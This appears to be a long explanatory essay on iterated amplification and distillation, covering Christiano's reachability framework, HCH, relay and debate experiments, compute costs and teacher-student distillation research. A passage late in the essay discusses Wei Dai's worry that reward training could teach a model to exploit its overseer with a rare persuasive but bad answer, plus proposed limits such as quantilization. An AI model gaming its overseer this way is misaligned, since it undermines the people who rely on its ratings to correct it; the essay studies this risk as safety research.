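Christiano takes a class 𝒜 of policies that engineers can run efficiently. He writes A ⪰ B if we would be at least as happy with A as with B in any situation likely to arise. A policy C is *reachable* from A if A⁺ ⪰ C, or if C is reachable from some B in 𝒜 that is itself reachable from A. Ideally, every policy in 𝒜 would be reachable from ∅.

An *obstruction* is a division of 𝒜 into a lower part 𝓛 and an upper part 𝓗 such that no policy in 𝓛 can be amplified to match or exceed any policy in 𝓗. A loop that starts with a policy in 𝓛 therefore never reaches 𝓗.

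Christiano's example is a person whose brain contains a random function f, which assigns 0 or 1 to every string of bits. The only way to learn a value of f is to read the string to this person, one bit per second, and ask. If each person in the procedure lasts a day, or 86,400 seconds, nobody can hear a string of 86,401 bits. Because f is random, its values on shorter strings don't help predict its value on this one. So neither a million people with a day each nor a million rounds of training can find that value, though one person with an extra second could.

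How much this matters depends on what f contains. If f contains random bits, any other random bits would work as well. If it contains details of the person's values, Christiano thinks a system with only the basics (avoiding anything terrible and keeping people in control) could get by until it learned more. It is a problem if f contains useful knowledge, such as how to make accurate predictions, because a rival system with that knowledge might outcompete one without it.

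Christiano also described reachability as a chain in which each policy is no better than the amplification of the one before. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, pointed out in the comments that this isn't equivalent to the definition if some policies can't be ranked. For example, if neither an amplified chemist nor a lawyer is better than the other, the looser wording would let the chain move from chemistry to law even though amplification didn't produce the lawyer's skills. Shah proposed requiring each amplification to be at least as good as the next policy.

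Reachability allows the designers to amplify a policy, choose something worse than the result, and amplify that. Chris Leong objects that a worse policy may amplify better. Suppose one model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and sounds equally sure of all its answers, while another answers 75 correctly and admits it doesn't know the other 25. The second model gets fewer answers right, but a person coordinating copies of it knows which 25 questions to split further. A person coordinating copies of the first can't tell which 20 answers are wrong.

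The loop can use a deliberately weakened policy, while the unrolled tree always uses the full amplified one. But if the designers can state their rule for choosing the weaker policy, such as "say so when you aren't sure", everyone in the tree can follow it too. The loop would have an advantage only if the designers found the weaker policy by searching through 𝒜 for models that happen to amplify well. Leong thought finding the best one didn't look tractable, and another commenter, Hoagy, added that the number of candidates is exponentially large.

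### A textbook that none of its writers understands

The function f is artificial, so Christiano also gives a more natural case. The task is to write a very good textbook on general relativity, and H is a person who works for one day and has never encountered calculus. A current language model has read many accounts of general relativity, but the example leaves out such knowledge to see what collaboration can do alone. There may be nothing H could read in a day that would explain the theory well enough for H to understand it. If so, Ω has to produce the book without any copy of H understanding the theory. The understanding has to be spread over a great many copies, which must still write individual sentences that explain the theory correctly.

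Two years after writing this, Christiano was fairly hopeful. Cousin_it asked what a tree could do if it had ten levels and each person had one day and ten questions. Christiano guessed that this was roughly what it would take to get from no calculus to general relativity, but added that it was hard to know and that "most people aren't so optimistic". Such a tree contains about 1.1 billion people, who would do three million years of work in total. Cousin_it replied that one day isn't enough even to become fluent in calculus, and asked what a typical day would look like at each level, which nobody in the thread described.

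Christiano's guess assumed that people in the tree could use pointers. In the stronger schemes in *Capability amplification*, the copies share a large external memory, run programs on it and send each other references to its contents. Someone drafting a sentence about curvature could ask a new copy whether it agrees with entry 5,201, without having read that entry. So the length of a message no longer limits what it can convey. But one person can still grasp only so much in a day, and somebody has to realise that entry 5,201 is the relevant one, which is often something an expert knows and a newcomer doesn't.

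In principle, a tree of people with a shared memory can do anything a computer can, because each person can carry out one step of a program and leave the result for the next. One of Christiano's critics imagined people who know arithmetic and could learn algebra by the evening, and asked how any number of them could design a method of training neural networks that uses second derivatives. The critic worried that they could do it only by running a program none of them understood, and so would contribute only labour. Christiano agreed that people with good aims could run a program with bad aims this way. He thought the underlying disagreement was about how far thinking can be split into pieces, and hoped that experiments would settle it.

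### One long life or many short ones

Chantiel's group has unlimited time, so it is at least as strong as a tree of one-day people. One patient person could do all seven jobs in the addition example, clearing the desk between jobs, and a larger group could work through a larger tree. The function f shows that a tree of one-day people can't always match the group. Christiano has accepted that amplification can't do better than letting a person think for as long as they like, though it's uncertain whether an imitation of a person would stay sensible for that long.

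But the length of H's life is separate from the number of rounds. Engineers who have imitators that work well for a year can use them in one large tree or in the human's place in the loop. Chantiel's group beats a tree of one-day people because its members live longer, and it would beat the loop's one-day people for the same reason. The designers of both schemes prefer short tasks because training data for them is easier to collect. As a commenter on *Solving math problems by relay* noted, you can collect plenty of samples of what a person does in ten minutes, but not in ten years.

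The experiment behind that post tested very short lives. From September to November 2018, each player worked on a programming problem for ten minutes, then handed the code and notes to someone who had seen none of the earlier work. The players solved some of the problems, but less efficiently than one person working alone. One player recalled opening a ten-page document that listed everything earlier players had tried but gave no clear next step. In a few cases, players spent the whole ten minutes reading. The work went best when someone had left a self-contained task. For example, one problem about prime numbers needed a fast test of whether a number is prime, which a player could write without understanding the rest.

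One organiser of the relay experiment didn't think the result settled much, because the difficulty might have come from the choice of problems, the make-up of the teams or the software. A relay is also a chain, whereas in a tree one person can hand out several jobs and see all the results. Still, the experiment illustrates what a limit on working time does. As the notes grow, reading them takes up more of each person's turn, until nobody has time to add to them. Some players noticed this and wrote in the shared document that people should spend their turns tidying it.

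Ought, a research organisation that studied how to split up thinking, found a similar difficulty in judging arguments. In its experiment (Ought, 2020), an expert read a film review by Roger Ebert, made a claim about the review that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false, and backed it with subclaims and short quotations. A second expert chose quotations to rebut each step. Judges who hadn't read the review each saw a single step, and Ought accepted a claim only if the judges found every step likely to be valid.

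Judges who saw only the bare claim did no better than chance. With one level of quotations, the method classified 65 per cent of claims correctly, and with subclaims as well, 69 per cent. Calling every claim false would have scored about 51 per cent. The method's scores are inflated because Ought chose the settings for combining the judgements after seeing the data. With other settings, the deeper trees scored 59 or 55 per cent, so the results don't show whether the second level helped.

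The mistakes are more informative. One false claim was that a film was about high-school activists. The quotations supporting it included the words "kids" and "brats", which the reviewer used for immature people in their twenties. Details scattered through the review made this clear (one character is a college graduate, for example), but they were hard to condense into a short quotation. In another review, a paragraph describing a woman's string of bad encounters was plainly favourable to the film, although no single sentence in it was. Ought expected larger trees to handle such cases better, and they might, since people could add subclaims about tone or the characters' ages. But someone would still have to know which subclaims to add, and the expert who could tell had read the whole review.

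### Ramanujan and the limits of explicit steps

The mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan, famous for apparently inexplicable insights, seems to be a hard case for any tree that works by explicit steps. In *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* (2019), Alex Zhu was satisfied that explicit verbal reasoning is good enough to check results like Ramanujan's, because later mathematicians have proved nearly all of his roughly 3,900 results. But Zhu saw no reason to think it could reproduce the intuitions that led to them.

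The question in Zhu's title comes from Christiano's idea of *ascription universality*. A question-answering system is universal in this sense if, given slightly more resources, it is better informed than any particular computation, whatever beliefs we might reasonably read into that computation. Christiano (2019), in *Towards formalizing universality*, makes "better informed" precise from the point of view of an onlooker. Write 𝔼 for the onlooker's expectations, and 𝔼¹ and 𝔼² for those of two reasoners. The first reasoner *dominates* the second if, for every bounded quantity X and every suitably simple fact Φ about the two reasoners' beliefs,

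𝔼[X | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)] = 𝔼[𝔼¹[X] | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)].

If the onlooker learns that the first reasoner expects X to be 30 and the second expects 70, the onlooker's own estimate is 30, because the first reasoner has already taken account of everything useful in the second's opinion. Zhu worried that HCH couldn't do the same with the opinions of a theorem-proving program that reasoned as Ramanujan did.

A commenter replying to Zhu suggested that HCH would have to examine the program to learn why it worked, then reason in the same way. The commenter found this plausible but doubted that HCH could do it with only slightly more resources than the program used. The resources needed might grow faster than any polynomial in the program's size. HCH might even need a new theory of uncertainty about mathematical facts to make sense of the program's choices.

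Christiano asked for less than a full explanation. Suppose a program forecasts the stock market by an odd calculation on a large table of numbers. HCH can learn from the program's record that its forecasts are good without understanding why. The hard part is working out what the rest of the table implies about the world and whether to believe those implications. Christiano was tentatively optimistic that a careful reasoner could do this, but called the discussion "pretty speculative". Christiano also acknowledged that severe limits on what each human may read would make some of their knowledge unusable, because people can draw on it only when they see a lot of material at once.

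A later commenter on Zhu's post thought the legend misleading. One famous story concerns a street with houses numbered 1 to n. The numbers to the left of house x add up to the same total as the numbers to its right, n lies between 50 and 500, and the puzzle is to find both. Ramanujan is supposed to have known at once that the answer was a continued fraction. But the condition is the same as x² = n(n + 1)/2. Multiplying both sides by eight and adding one gives

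(2n + 1)² − 8x² = 1.

This is a case of Pell's equation, which mathematicians routinely solve with continued fractions. The solution in the required range is n = 288 and x = 204. The commenter thought an experienced mathematician could see the connection within a minute. Bruce Berndt, who proved each of the 3,542 theorems in Ramanujan's early notebooks, believed that Ramanujan had worked out every step. On this view, anyone who can imitate today's best mathematicians can imitate Ramanujan.

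That favors plain imitation if the imitators are copies of people who already have the expertise, but it helps a tree of beginners less. Each step in the house puzzle is easy to check, and a one-day person who knew algebra could do any of them on request. The commenter attributes thinking of Pell's equation to hundreds or thousands of hours of practice in one area of mathematics. Nobody in the tree has had that practice, and in the unrolled version of the loop nobody ever will. For repeated training to supply the equivalent, X has to develop it in its weights from many worked answers, then propose steps that the people consulting it would not have thought of.

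## What does iteration save in computation and human effort?

Even with perfect copying, when the loop and one large tree of imitators would give the same answers, their costs would be very different.

### A worked example

Suppose every question splits into ten subquestions, to a depth of six levels. All the schemes begin with a model that can do one person's short piece of work, so we can leave out the computation and human effort needed to build it. Each piece of work counts as one call, whether the model answers a question directly or splits it and combines the replies.

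A full tree has one model at the top, ten below it, a hundred below those, and so on down to a million at the bottom:

1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 + 10,000 + 100,000 + 1,000,000 = 1,111,111 calls.

(Six rounds that start from a random X correspond to a tree one level shorter, with 111,111 calls, because the first round only teaches X to imitate H.)

A single distillation requires a training set of, say, 100,000 questions with the tree's answers. Producing those answers takes about 111 billion calls before the fast model's training begins.

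In iterated amplification, the composite answers 100,000 questions in each of six rounds. Each answer takes 11 calls, one to the imitator in the human's seat and ten to the current X. That makes 1.1 million calls a round and 6.6 million in all. The same number of calls could label about six questions in a single distillation.

The loop needs less computation because X stores what it has learned. In the fourth round, each call to X replaces a tree of 1,111 calls. Christiano and colleagues liken this to dynamic programming, in which a program solves each small problem once and saves the answer in a table to reuse in larger problems. In the loop, a neural network takes the place of the table. The network can also answer small problems that it never saw in training, though it may get them wrong.

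The saving depends heavily on depth:

| Levels of splitting | Calls to label 100,000 questions with the full tree | Calls for the loop | Tree's cost as a multiple of the loop's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 million | 1.1 million | 1 |
| 2 | 11 million | 2.2 million | 5 |
| 3 | 111 million | 3.3 million | 34 |
| 4 | 1.1 billion | 4.4 million | 250 |
| 6 | 111 billion | 6.6 million | 17,000 |

With one level, the two procedures are identical. Each extra level multiplies the number of calls in the tree by ten but adds only 1.1 million calls to the loop. Clumsy splitting therefore matters less with the loop. If people split questions so badly that they need twelve levels instead of six, the loop needs twice as many calls, while the tree needs 1.1 trillion for a single question.

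The example assumes that 100,000 questions are enough to teach X each round's new ability, and that X is large enough to hold it. Evans and colleagues say a key property of the method is that engineers never have to run the full tree during training. They add that a model can't, in general, reproduce the result of an exponentially large tree in one call. Partial success can still be useful, as AlphaZero shows. Its network plays Go and chess impressively by human standards, though it doesn't reproduce perfect play, which would take an astronomically large search.

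### Few questions or many

Running the tree for six questions takes about 6.7 million calls, roughly as many as the loop uses to make its training data, so someone with only six questions might as well run the tree.

Training also takes computation, which raises this break-even point. In the 2018 experiments, training X on the composite's answers took about as much computation as producing them. At that ratio, the loop in the example uses the equivalent of 13.2 million calls, and the tree uses less computation for fewer than about twelve questions. The size of the training set matters more. If X needed ten million questions a round instead of 100,000, the loop would use the equivalent of 1.3 billion calls, and the break-even point would rise to about 1,200 questions.

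A company that expects a million questions from customers is far beyond either figure. The tree would need more than a trillion calls to answer them, and the trained X would need a million. But some proposed uses of these systems involve very few questions. A government that wants the best available plan for one pandemic, or a laboratory that wants one hard theorem proved, could reasonably pay for a million calls. An unusual question is also more likely to fall outside the pool that X trained on, which is another reason to run the tree for it.

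### Chantiel's fast approximator

Chantiel suggested that engineers could avoid simulating a huge group in full by training a general approximator, a system that estimates the result of a long computation without carrying it out. They would then define a computation in which a very large number of imitated people work together, and have the approximator estimate its result. Chantiel compared this to calculating gravity, where a program can ignore small, distant bodies and treat a cluster as one mass. The approximator might likewise predict what a group would conclude without simulating every member, and skip people who would contribute nothing.

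Skipping people could help a great deal. If the approximator could rule out half the subquestions at every level, the tree in the example would shrink from 1.1 million calls to 19,531. Labelling 100,000 questions with this smaller tree would take about two billion calls, although the loop's total would also fall, to 3.6 million. It is hard to know whom to skip, though. Astronomers know beforehand that gravity weakens with distance, but there is no comparable rule for which of a thousand researchers will matter, and finding out may take much of the work that the approximator is supposed to avoid.

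Chantiel acknowledged that training data might be hard to get, because finding the exact results of long computations takes a lot of compute. If a thousand people were enough, as Chantiel thought possible, and each did one piece of work, labelling 100,000 questions would take 100 million calls. That is about fifteen times what the loop uses, but it may be feasible. However, Chantiel's group was supposed to have unlimited time, and if each member did a thousand pieces of work, each question would again take a million calls.

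Engineers already do something like this for small teams of AI agents. *AgentArk* (2026) describes how to distil a debate among several agents into a single model, which then answers in one go. The training has several versions that differ in what the student model learns from, but all of them require the same computation to run the debates that produce the data. That is manageable with a handful of agents but would not be with a million.

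Chantiel also suggested that the approximator could train on computations that already take fairly little compute, and learn general techniques such as grouping components and deciding when to stop. This might work, but engineers can only check the approximator against exact results that are feasible to compute. If it did well on groups of a hundred, they still wouldn't know how well it would do on groups of a million.

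Engineers could get training data for larger groups without running every member. They could first train the approximator on groups of eleven, each with one coordinator and ten helpers. They could then replace each helper with an approximated group of eleven, so that eleven calls do the work of 111 people, and train the approximator on the results. Repeating this step would extend it to groups of 1,111 and then 11,111. But this is iterated amplification, and it brings back the build-up of errors that Chantiel wanted to avoid. Without it, engineers have to run the large groups in full or trust the approximator on groups that nobody has run.

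### What the 2018 experiments measured

The five puzzles that Christiano and colleagues used all gave X a large set of facts and asked questions about it. H, the hand-written program, never saw the whole set, though it could look up single facts. The paper reports how many times training had to consult H for each puzzle:

| Puzzle | What X has to work out | Queries to H |
|---|---|---|
| Chained definitions | The value of one of 64 variables, when most are defined in terms of two earlier ones | 6,000 |
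| Repeated shuffles | Where an item stands after up to 63 repetitions of a shuffle | 7,000 |
| Pattern sums | The total of a function over every six-digit binary string that fits a pattern with blanks | 10,000 |
| Linked groups | Which label belongs to the group of linked points that contains a given point | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | The distance between two of 64 points joined by 128 one-way links | 24,000 |

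Iterated amplification took slightly more training steps than supervised learning on correct answers, but it learned the same puzzles from thousands of queries to H instead of tens of millions of examples. OpenAI hoped for this result when it announced the work, since the aim was to match supervised learning with less information, not to surpass it.

Iteration could save a lot of human effort. If each query took a person ten minutes, the 24,000 queries for the shortest-path puzzle would take 4,000 hours, or about two working years. Producing ten million finished answers at the same rate would take more than 800 working years. Christiano and colleagues expect realistic tasks to need far more queries, because predicting what a person would ask might take a high-quality language model. But they think learning to split problems would probably take less effort than learning to solve them.

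Not all of this saving comes from iteration. Engineers could train the same human predictor, H′, from the same few thousand queries and put copies of it in every position of one large tree, without asking people for anything more. A tree of real people is impractical because, at ten minutes a call, it would take more than 90 working years to answer one question of the size in the worked example. Compared with the tree of imitators, iteration saves only computation.

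Someone on LessWrong asked Rohin Shah why a model that can learn hard answers from a team couldn't learn them from one patient person. He replied that it could, but less efficiently. Engineers can improve a distilled model by giving it more data or better answers to learn from. Shah expected alternating the two to be much more efficient than relying on data alone. The 2018 results fit that expectation but don't test it, because the stand-in for the human never supplied finished answers to hard questions.

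Iterated amplification also used about twice as much computation per question as supervised learning. To produce one training example, the system called X and H′ between three and ten times each. It then trained X on that example about ten times before discarding it, so producing examples took about as long as learning from them. The researchers ran the extra work in parallel on a second machine so that training would not take longer. They also had X process each set of facts once and then answer many questions about it, which sped up training about tenfold.

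Accuracy fell slightly with depth. In the shuffle puzzle, the researchers tracked X and the composite separately at each level of halving, from two or three shuffles up to the range from 32 to 63. X was always a little less accurate than the composite it was copying. The composite was a little less accurate at each level than X was at the level below, because it needed several correct replies from X to get one answer right. The losses stayed small over only five levels, and how fast they would grow over many more is a separate question. The accuracy curves also drop sharply at intervals because the puzzles got harder during training, not because of amplification. Training began with sets of eight facts and moved to larger ones, up to 64, whenever X reached 85 per cent accuracy.

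The researchers acknowledge that their experiments can't show whether people could split interesting problems, because no person split any problem in them. They compared the loop with only one alternative, supervised learning on correct answers. They didn't build one large tree of H′, train X once on its answers and measure the resources this took.

The comparison with supervised learning gives a hint of how a single distillation would have done on some puzzles. The halving rule for shuffles is exact, so a flawless tree would have produced the same correct answers that the supervised model learned from, and that model did slightly better than the loop. Working out 63 shuffles takes 31 pieces of work, against three calls for the composite in the loop, so labelling the hardest questions would have taken about ten times as much work. OpenAI wrote in its announcement that piecing solutions together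 by hand would take "exponentially much effort". That is true as the puzzles grow, but this one was too small for the two schemes to differ much.

The shortest-path puzzle makes better use of the loop. To find the first step from one point towards another, H asks X the same question, then gets a second suggestion by asking X again or choosing a neighbour at random. If both are possible first steps, H has X estimate which is closer to the goal and keeps that one. X starts each round from its previous best guess. A tree would have to rebuild every earlier guess from random choices, and the question would not get smaller from one level to the next.

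### Paying in training or at use

The tree and the loop both use computation to improve on a weak model, but they use it at different times. The best measurements of this tradeoff come from Hex, a board game in which two players each try to connect opposite sides of the board. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 networks using AlphaZero's method, in which each network learns from its own searches. Jones then varied how many positions the trained networks searched before each move, from one to 512.

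On a nine-by-nine board, a player trained with ten times as much computation could search about fifteen times less and still play equally well, until the search was down to a single position. This surprised Jones, who had expected that improving play through search would take much less computation than improving it through training. Jones's explanation is that a search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve the network's play in all of them.

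At that rate, raising training compute from T to 10T adds 9T and removes fourteen-fifteenths of the search compute. The extra training therefore saves compute overall once search would otherwise use more than about 9.6T in total. Below that, training less and searching more uses less compute. The Hex results are less informative about how many rounds to use, because Jones varied network size and training length, and every network learned with the same size of search. Each Hex game also has a winner, which gave training an outside standard that iterated amplification lacks.

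Toby Ord of the University of Oxford estimated a far worse rate for language models in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025). He compared two charts that OpenAI published with o1, its first model trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error) to write out long chains of reasoning before answering. Letting the model think a hundred times longer raised its score on a set of competition mathematics problems from about 20 to 80 per cent. A hundred times more reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33 to 66 per cent, so Ord calculated that the full gain would take a ten-thousandfold increase. On those figures, a hundredfold increase in training lets the model reach the same score with a tenth of the thinking. This reduces total computation only if the thinking would otherwise use more than about 110 times as much computation as the original training.

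Ord stresses that a developer pays for training once but for thinking every time someone uses the model. Developers accepted the poor rate of return from reinforcement learning because it began as a tiny part of the cost of training. Ord expected this to change as its cost grew to match that of the rest of training.

In *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, disputes both the estimate and its importance. It points out that Ord read the slopes from a few points on charts whose scales OpenAI had mostly removed, and that a better training algorithm can more than double the slope. It also estimates that the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls by a factor of roughly five to ten each year. On FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, OpenAI's o4-mini needed 43 million tokens (short pieces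 of text) to score about 27 per cent in April 2025. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about five million for the same score, but the cost fell only about threefold because its tokens were more expensive.

Distillation is one cause of the falling cost, since developers train small models to imitate the reasoning of large ones. Cheaper hardware and more concise reasoning also contribute, so the trend doesn't show how much distillation alone saves. Epoch AI warns that heavily distilled models seem more brittle and tend to do better on benchmarks than elsewhere. Ord's exchange rate comes from trial and error, whereas iterated amplification copies a teacher's finished answers, which may take much less computation. There doesn't seem to be a good measurement of the rate for repeated rounds of copying in language models.

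A designer who plans to run a large tree may also want a different model from one who plans to make a single call. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho and colleagues, 2026) studies systems that make several attempts at a question and count as successful if any attempt is right. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, then k attempts succeed with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Suppose ten calls to a small model that is right a fifth of the time cost the same as one call to a large model that is right half the time. At least one of the ten will be right about 89 per cent of the time.

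Roberts and colleagues fitted their formulas to 106 models with up to 901 million parameters. They found that anyone who expects to make many attempts at each question should train a much smaller model on much more text than the usual rule recommends. That suggests using small imitators, trained on a lot of text, in a tree that makes a million calls for each question. But the calculation counts a question as solved if any attempt is correct, so it assumes that something can pick out the right one. A person combining ten subanswers usually needs most or all of them to be right, so the advantage of many weak calls may disappear.

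Whether to do the computation during training or when answering can also vary from question to question. Evans and colleagues propose letting the trained model answer directly when it can and using the amplified version when it can't. In the worked example, if X used one extra level of splitting on a tenth of its questions, the average number of calls per question would rise from one to about two. That is still far fewer than a million, provided that X can tell which tenth needs the extra splitting.

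## Can a learner copy a far more capable process in one step?

If computation were unlimited, engineers could run the six-level tree from the worked example on as many questions as they liked, which would give a single distillation plenty of training data. But the model would still have to produce in one call answers that took the tree 1.1 million calls, and it would often fall short. Whether it would still be useful depends on what it does when it can't imitate the tree perfectly.

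### The robot that learns to fail

In *Against mimicry*, an essay on the website Arbital, Christiano illustrates this problem with a person training a robot to stack blocks. The person succeeds 95 per cent of the time, in about three seconds, and otherwise knocks the pile over. The robot needs ten seconds to stack the blocks, but it can knock them over almost exactly as the person does.

Under many natural definitions, the robot's best imitation is to fail every time, because the person fails 5 per cent of the time but never stacks slowly. An observer who sees one attempt and has to guess whose it was would be right 97.5 per cent of the time if the robot always fails, and 100 per cent if it always stacks slowly. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from the robot's behaviour to the person's is ln 20, or about 3, if the robot always fails, and infinite if it ever stacks slowly.

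We therefore want the robot to do something the person never does. Imitation appeals to safety researchers because a perfect copy "never does anything you wouldn't do", but Christiano concludes that an imperfect copy doesn't come with that guarantee, and that we wouldn't want it to.

A commenter wondered whether the trouble was only the robot's body. Christiano had already suggested that the person could operate the robot by remote control, so that both have the same movements available. Someone else replied that the robot might still fail to learn the right movements because its network is too small, it has seen too few examples, or its training got stuck. The first commenter also suggested scoring the robot by how far its results are from the person's, since a stack built slowly ends up looking much like one built quickly. That works for blocks, but a good measure of distance is hard to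 find for written answers. An answer that differs from the teacher's by one "not" has similar wording but may mean the opposite.

Cohen, who had proposed imitating a household, didn't think the example counted for much. Cohen argued that an approximately optimal predictor will learn as much as it can of what the human does, and will fail like the robot only if it has too little data or approximates badly. In Cohen's view, asking for a machine that simply gets the task done amounts to wishing for a safe general AI, which would be better than an imitator if anyone knew how to build one.

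Cohen's measure runs in the other direction, from the human's behaviour to the imitator's, but it gives the same result when the limitation is permanent. Suppose the robot can manage a fast stack at most once in a hundred attempts. Its best score comes from one fast stack and 99 failures, because slow stacks earn no credit, and more data wouldn't change this. Cohen's reply is stronger for plain imitation, where the teacher is a person and larger models can come closer to that person's behaviour. An amplified teacher has no fixed size. Christiano later explained that he had mostly been thinking of amplified teachers, and Wei Dai, another participant in these discussions, added that the model is bound to run out of capacity as the rounds continue. This problem arises in the loop's later rounds, but it arises immediately when a large tree is distilled in one step.

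### Predicting an answer and producing one

A language model writes one token at a time, and imitation trains it to predict each token of the teacher's answer from the tokens before it. Christiano pointed out that this prediction can be harder than producing a whole answer.

A person can pick two prime numbers, 37 and 41, multiply them and write "1,517 = 37 × 41". A computer can quickly do the same with primes hundreds of digits long. But a model learning to predict such lines is given the product first and has to predict the factors, and nobody knows a fast way to factorise numbers that large on an ordinary computer. Training would penalise the model for failing at this, even if it could write any number of correct lines using primes it chose itself.

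A large tree's answers may pose the same difficulty. If an answer opens with its conclusion, the model has to predict the result of a million calls before it has written down any working. The teacher could help by putting the working first, but the full working of a million calls would be far too long to copy. A model that reproduces most of the working might also not reach the right conclusion. Christiano compares this to a robot that roughly copies the movements for picking up a glass and may well fail to pick it up.

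### Rewarding the model for good answers

The obvious fix is to have the amplified system judge the model's answers instead of supplying answers for it to copy. In the version Christiano usually described, the model proposes two answers to a question, a person decides which is better by asking copies of the model subquestions, and training makes the preferred kind of answer more likely. Similarly, a robot rewarded when the blocks are standing would learn to stack them slowly.

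William_S (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Iterated Amplification Framework*, asked whether this changes what the loop can do. In the first of two procedures, the system samples many answers, has the amplified overseer rate each one, and trains the model to give the one with the highest rating. In the second, the model gives an answer X and training adjusts its parameters along

rating(X) × ∇ log p(X),

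where p(X) is the probability the model gave to X. High ratings therefore push the probability up more than low ones. With perfect distillation and unlimited computation, both procedures converge on whichever answer the overseer rates highest. In practice, William_S expected the first to learn faster from good human examples and to produce fewer surprises. The second could be faster when the examples are poor or hard to reproduce exactly, as in the case of the robot.

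Rohin Shah objected that the first procedure is already reinforcement learning. A true imitator would train on the answers the amplified system actually gives. Dai thought this difference mattered for safety, because a cautious overseer might deliberately search through only a few answers, and an imitator would copy that restraint.

Dai also worried that reward would teach the model to exploit its overseer. Suppose one answer in ten million is bad but persuades the overseer to give it a top rating. Long training will eventually sample that answer, reward it and make it more common. William_S agreed, but thought imitation had the same problem if the person being copied could search over answers freely. One hope was to give the overseer more computation for each new sample, so that it keeps ahead of the search. Another was to let it reject many good answers to avoid accepting a bad one. Nobody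 had shown that either would work.

Christiano responded to the same worry elsewhere by saying that designers have to fix the overseer's weaknesses anyway. Searching over many actions for the highest-scoring one is a good algorithm, and a system that never used it would struggle to compete. Dai answered that a search the overseer runs is probably safer than one built into training, since the overseer knows the particular case and can decide how many candidates to try. Dai's point seems right, but it supports having a careful overseer and leaves open how a weaker model would learn to copy that care.

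Designers could also limit how far the model drifts from an imitated policy. Christiano suggested capping the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two. Dai suggested quantilization, which means choosing at random from, say, the best-rated tenth of the answers an imitator would give. No answer can then become more than ten times as likely as it was under imitation, so the one-in-ten-million exploit would turn up at most once in a million answers. Both ideas depend on the imitator being reasonably good to begin with. If Christiano's robot has learned to fail every time, for example, the best tenth of its attempts are failures too.

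### Changing what the teacher does

In *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, Christiano proposes that the human should perform the task in a way the machine can copy. An evaluator program learns to tell the human's attempts from the machine's, and training rewards the machine for attempts that the evaluator attributes to the human. The human tries to be mistaken for the machine, but must always complete the task. In the block example, the evaluator would learn that three-second stacks come from the human, so the human would slow down to ten seconds, which the robot could match exactly.

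*Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, another of Christiano's essays, uses a video game to show why the human has to adapt. The human sometimes collects a star, which the machine can't learn to do. Because the evaluator uses stars to tell the human from the machine, the machine may keep trying to collect them and score very few points, although it could have matched the human's score by other means. If the human stops collecting stars, the evaluator has to find some other difference. Christiano adds that researchers already do something like this informally, by choosing tasks and demonstrations that their systems can manage.

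The method teaches only what Christiano calls the "intersection" of the two players' abilities. If the human can only walk and the machine can only crawl, it teaches no movement. The human also has to understand the evaluator well enough to know what to change. Cohen thought this might be the worst of both worlds, or at least no better than imitation. Christiano expected to need repeated rounds to get from the intersection to the machine's full abilities.

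With a single distillation, the proposal would limit the whole tree to answers a single fast model could give, which gives up much of the reason for building the tree. In the loop, the restriction gives up less, because each teacher is only one level of splitting ahead of its student.

### What happens when the teacher is too strong

Distillation researchers have tested part of this, mostly with large neural networks teaching small ones. In *Improved Knowledge Distillation via Teacher Assistant*, Mirzadeh, Farajtabar and colleagues (2019) trained a two-layer network to classify small photographs, using teachers with four, six, eight and ten layers. Larger teachers were more accurate, but as teacher size increased, the student improved at first and then got worse. The larger teachers were harder to copy, and they were also more certain of their answers, which gave the student less information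 about which wrong answers were nearly right.

The researchers then put a medium-sized network, which they called a teacher assistant, between the two. The large network taught the assistant, and the assistant taught the student. These are the percentages of pictures that the students classified correctly:

| Picture set and student | No teacher | Taught by the large network | Taught by an assistant |
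|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes), 2 layers | 70.16 | 72.57 | 73.51 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes), 2 layers | 41.09 | 44.57 | 44.92 |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes), ResNet of size 14 | 65.20 | 66.60 | 67.36 |

The assistant added less than one percentage point in each of these cases, though it added 1.35 and 1.48 points in two other comparisons on CIFAR-10. Each figure in the table is the best test result from 120 trials with different settings, which makes differences this small less certain. A badly chosen assistant could make the student less accurate than direct teaching would. On CIFAR-100, this happened with an eight-layer assistant, which left the student at 44.28% accuracy. The best assistants had an accuracy about halfway between the teacher's and the student's. On CIFAR-100, the complete chain from ten layers through eight, six and four to two gave the best result.

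Mirzadeh and colleagues explain the gain with an error bound, in which part of a student's error after n examples is proportional to 1/n^α. The exponent α lies between ½ and 1 and is smaller when the teacher is harder to copy. With a million examples, an α of 0.5 gives 1/1,000. If splitting the jump in two raises α to 0.75 for each half, the two errors add up to about 1/16,000. But the researchers assume that smaller gaps raise α, and that the errors more examples can't remove add up to no more over two steps than over one. *Chain-based Distillation for Effective Initialization of Variable-Sized Small Language Models* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for language models from a similar assumption about learning rates. The bounds give conditions under which a chain would do better than a single step, but experiments have to establish whether those conditions hold.

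*Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), by Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues at Apple, is the largest study of the gap. They trained language models with between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens, and fitted a formula that predicts a student's error to within about 1 per cent. They found the same rise and fall, with better teachers producing worse students past some point. A teacher's size and training data affected the student only by changing how well the teacher predicted text. When the researchers included the computation needed to train and run the teacher, the best teacher size grew with the computation available until the teacher was slightly larger than the student, and then levelled off.

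Busbridge and colleagues also found that, given enough data, ordinary training on text always matches or beats distillation. This matters less for amplification, because ordinary training needs a supply of correct answers, and the teacher's answers are the only ones available for the questions amplification is meant to reach.

### On-policy distillation

Much recent work uses on-policy distillation, in which the student writes an answer and the teacher scores each token of it. This gives the student practice in situations that arise from its own mistakes, which a fixed set of the teacher's answers would not include. The usual score penalises the student for anything the teacher would rarely write, and is the same divergence that makes Christiano's robot fail. *Teacher-Guided Policy Optimization for On-Policy Reasoning Distillation under Large Policy Divergence* (2026) reports that training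 with this score becomes unstable when teacher and student behave very differently.

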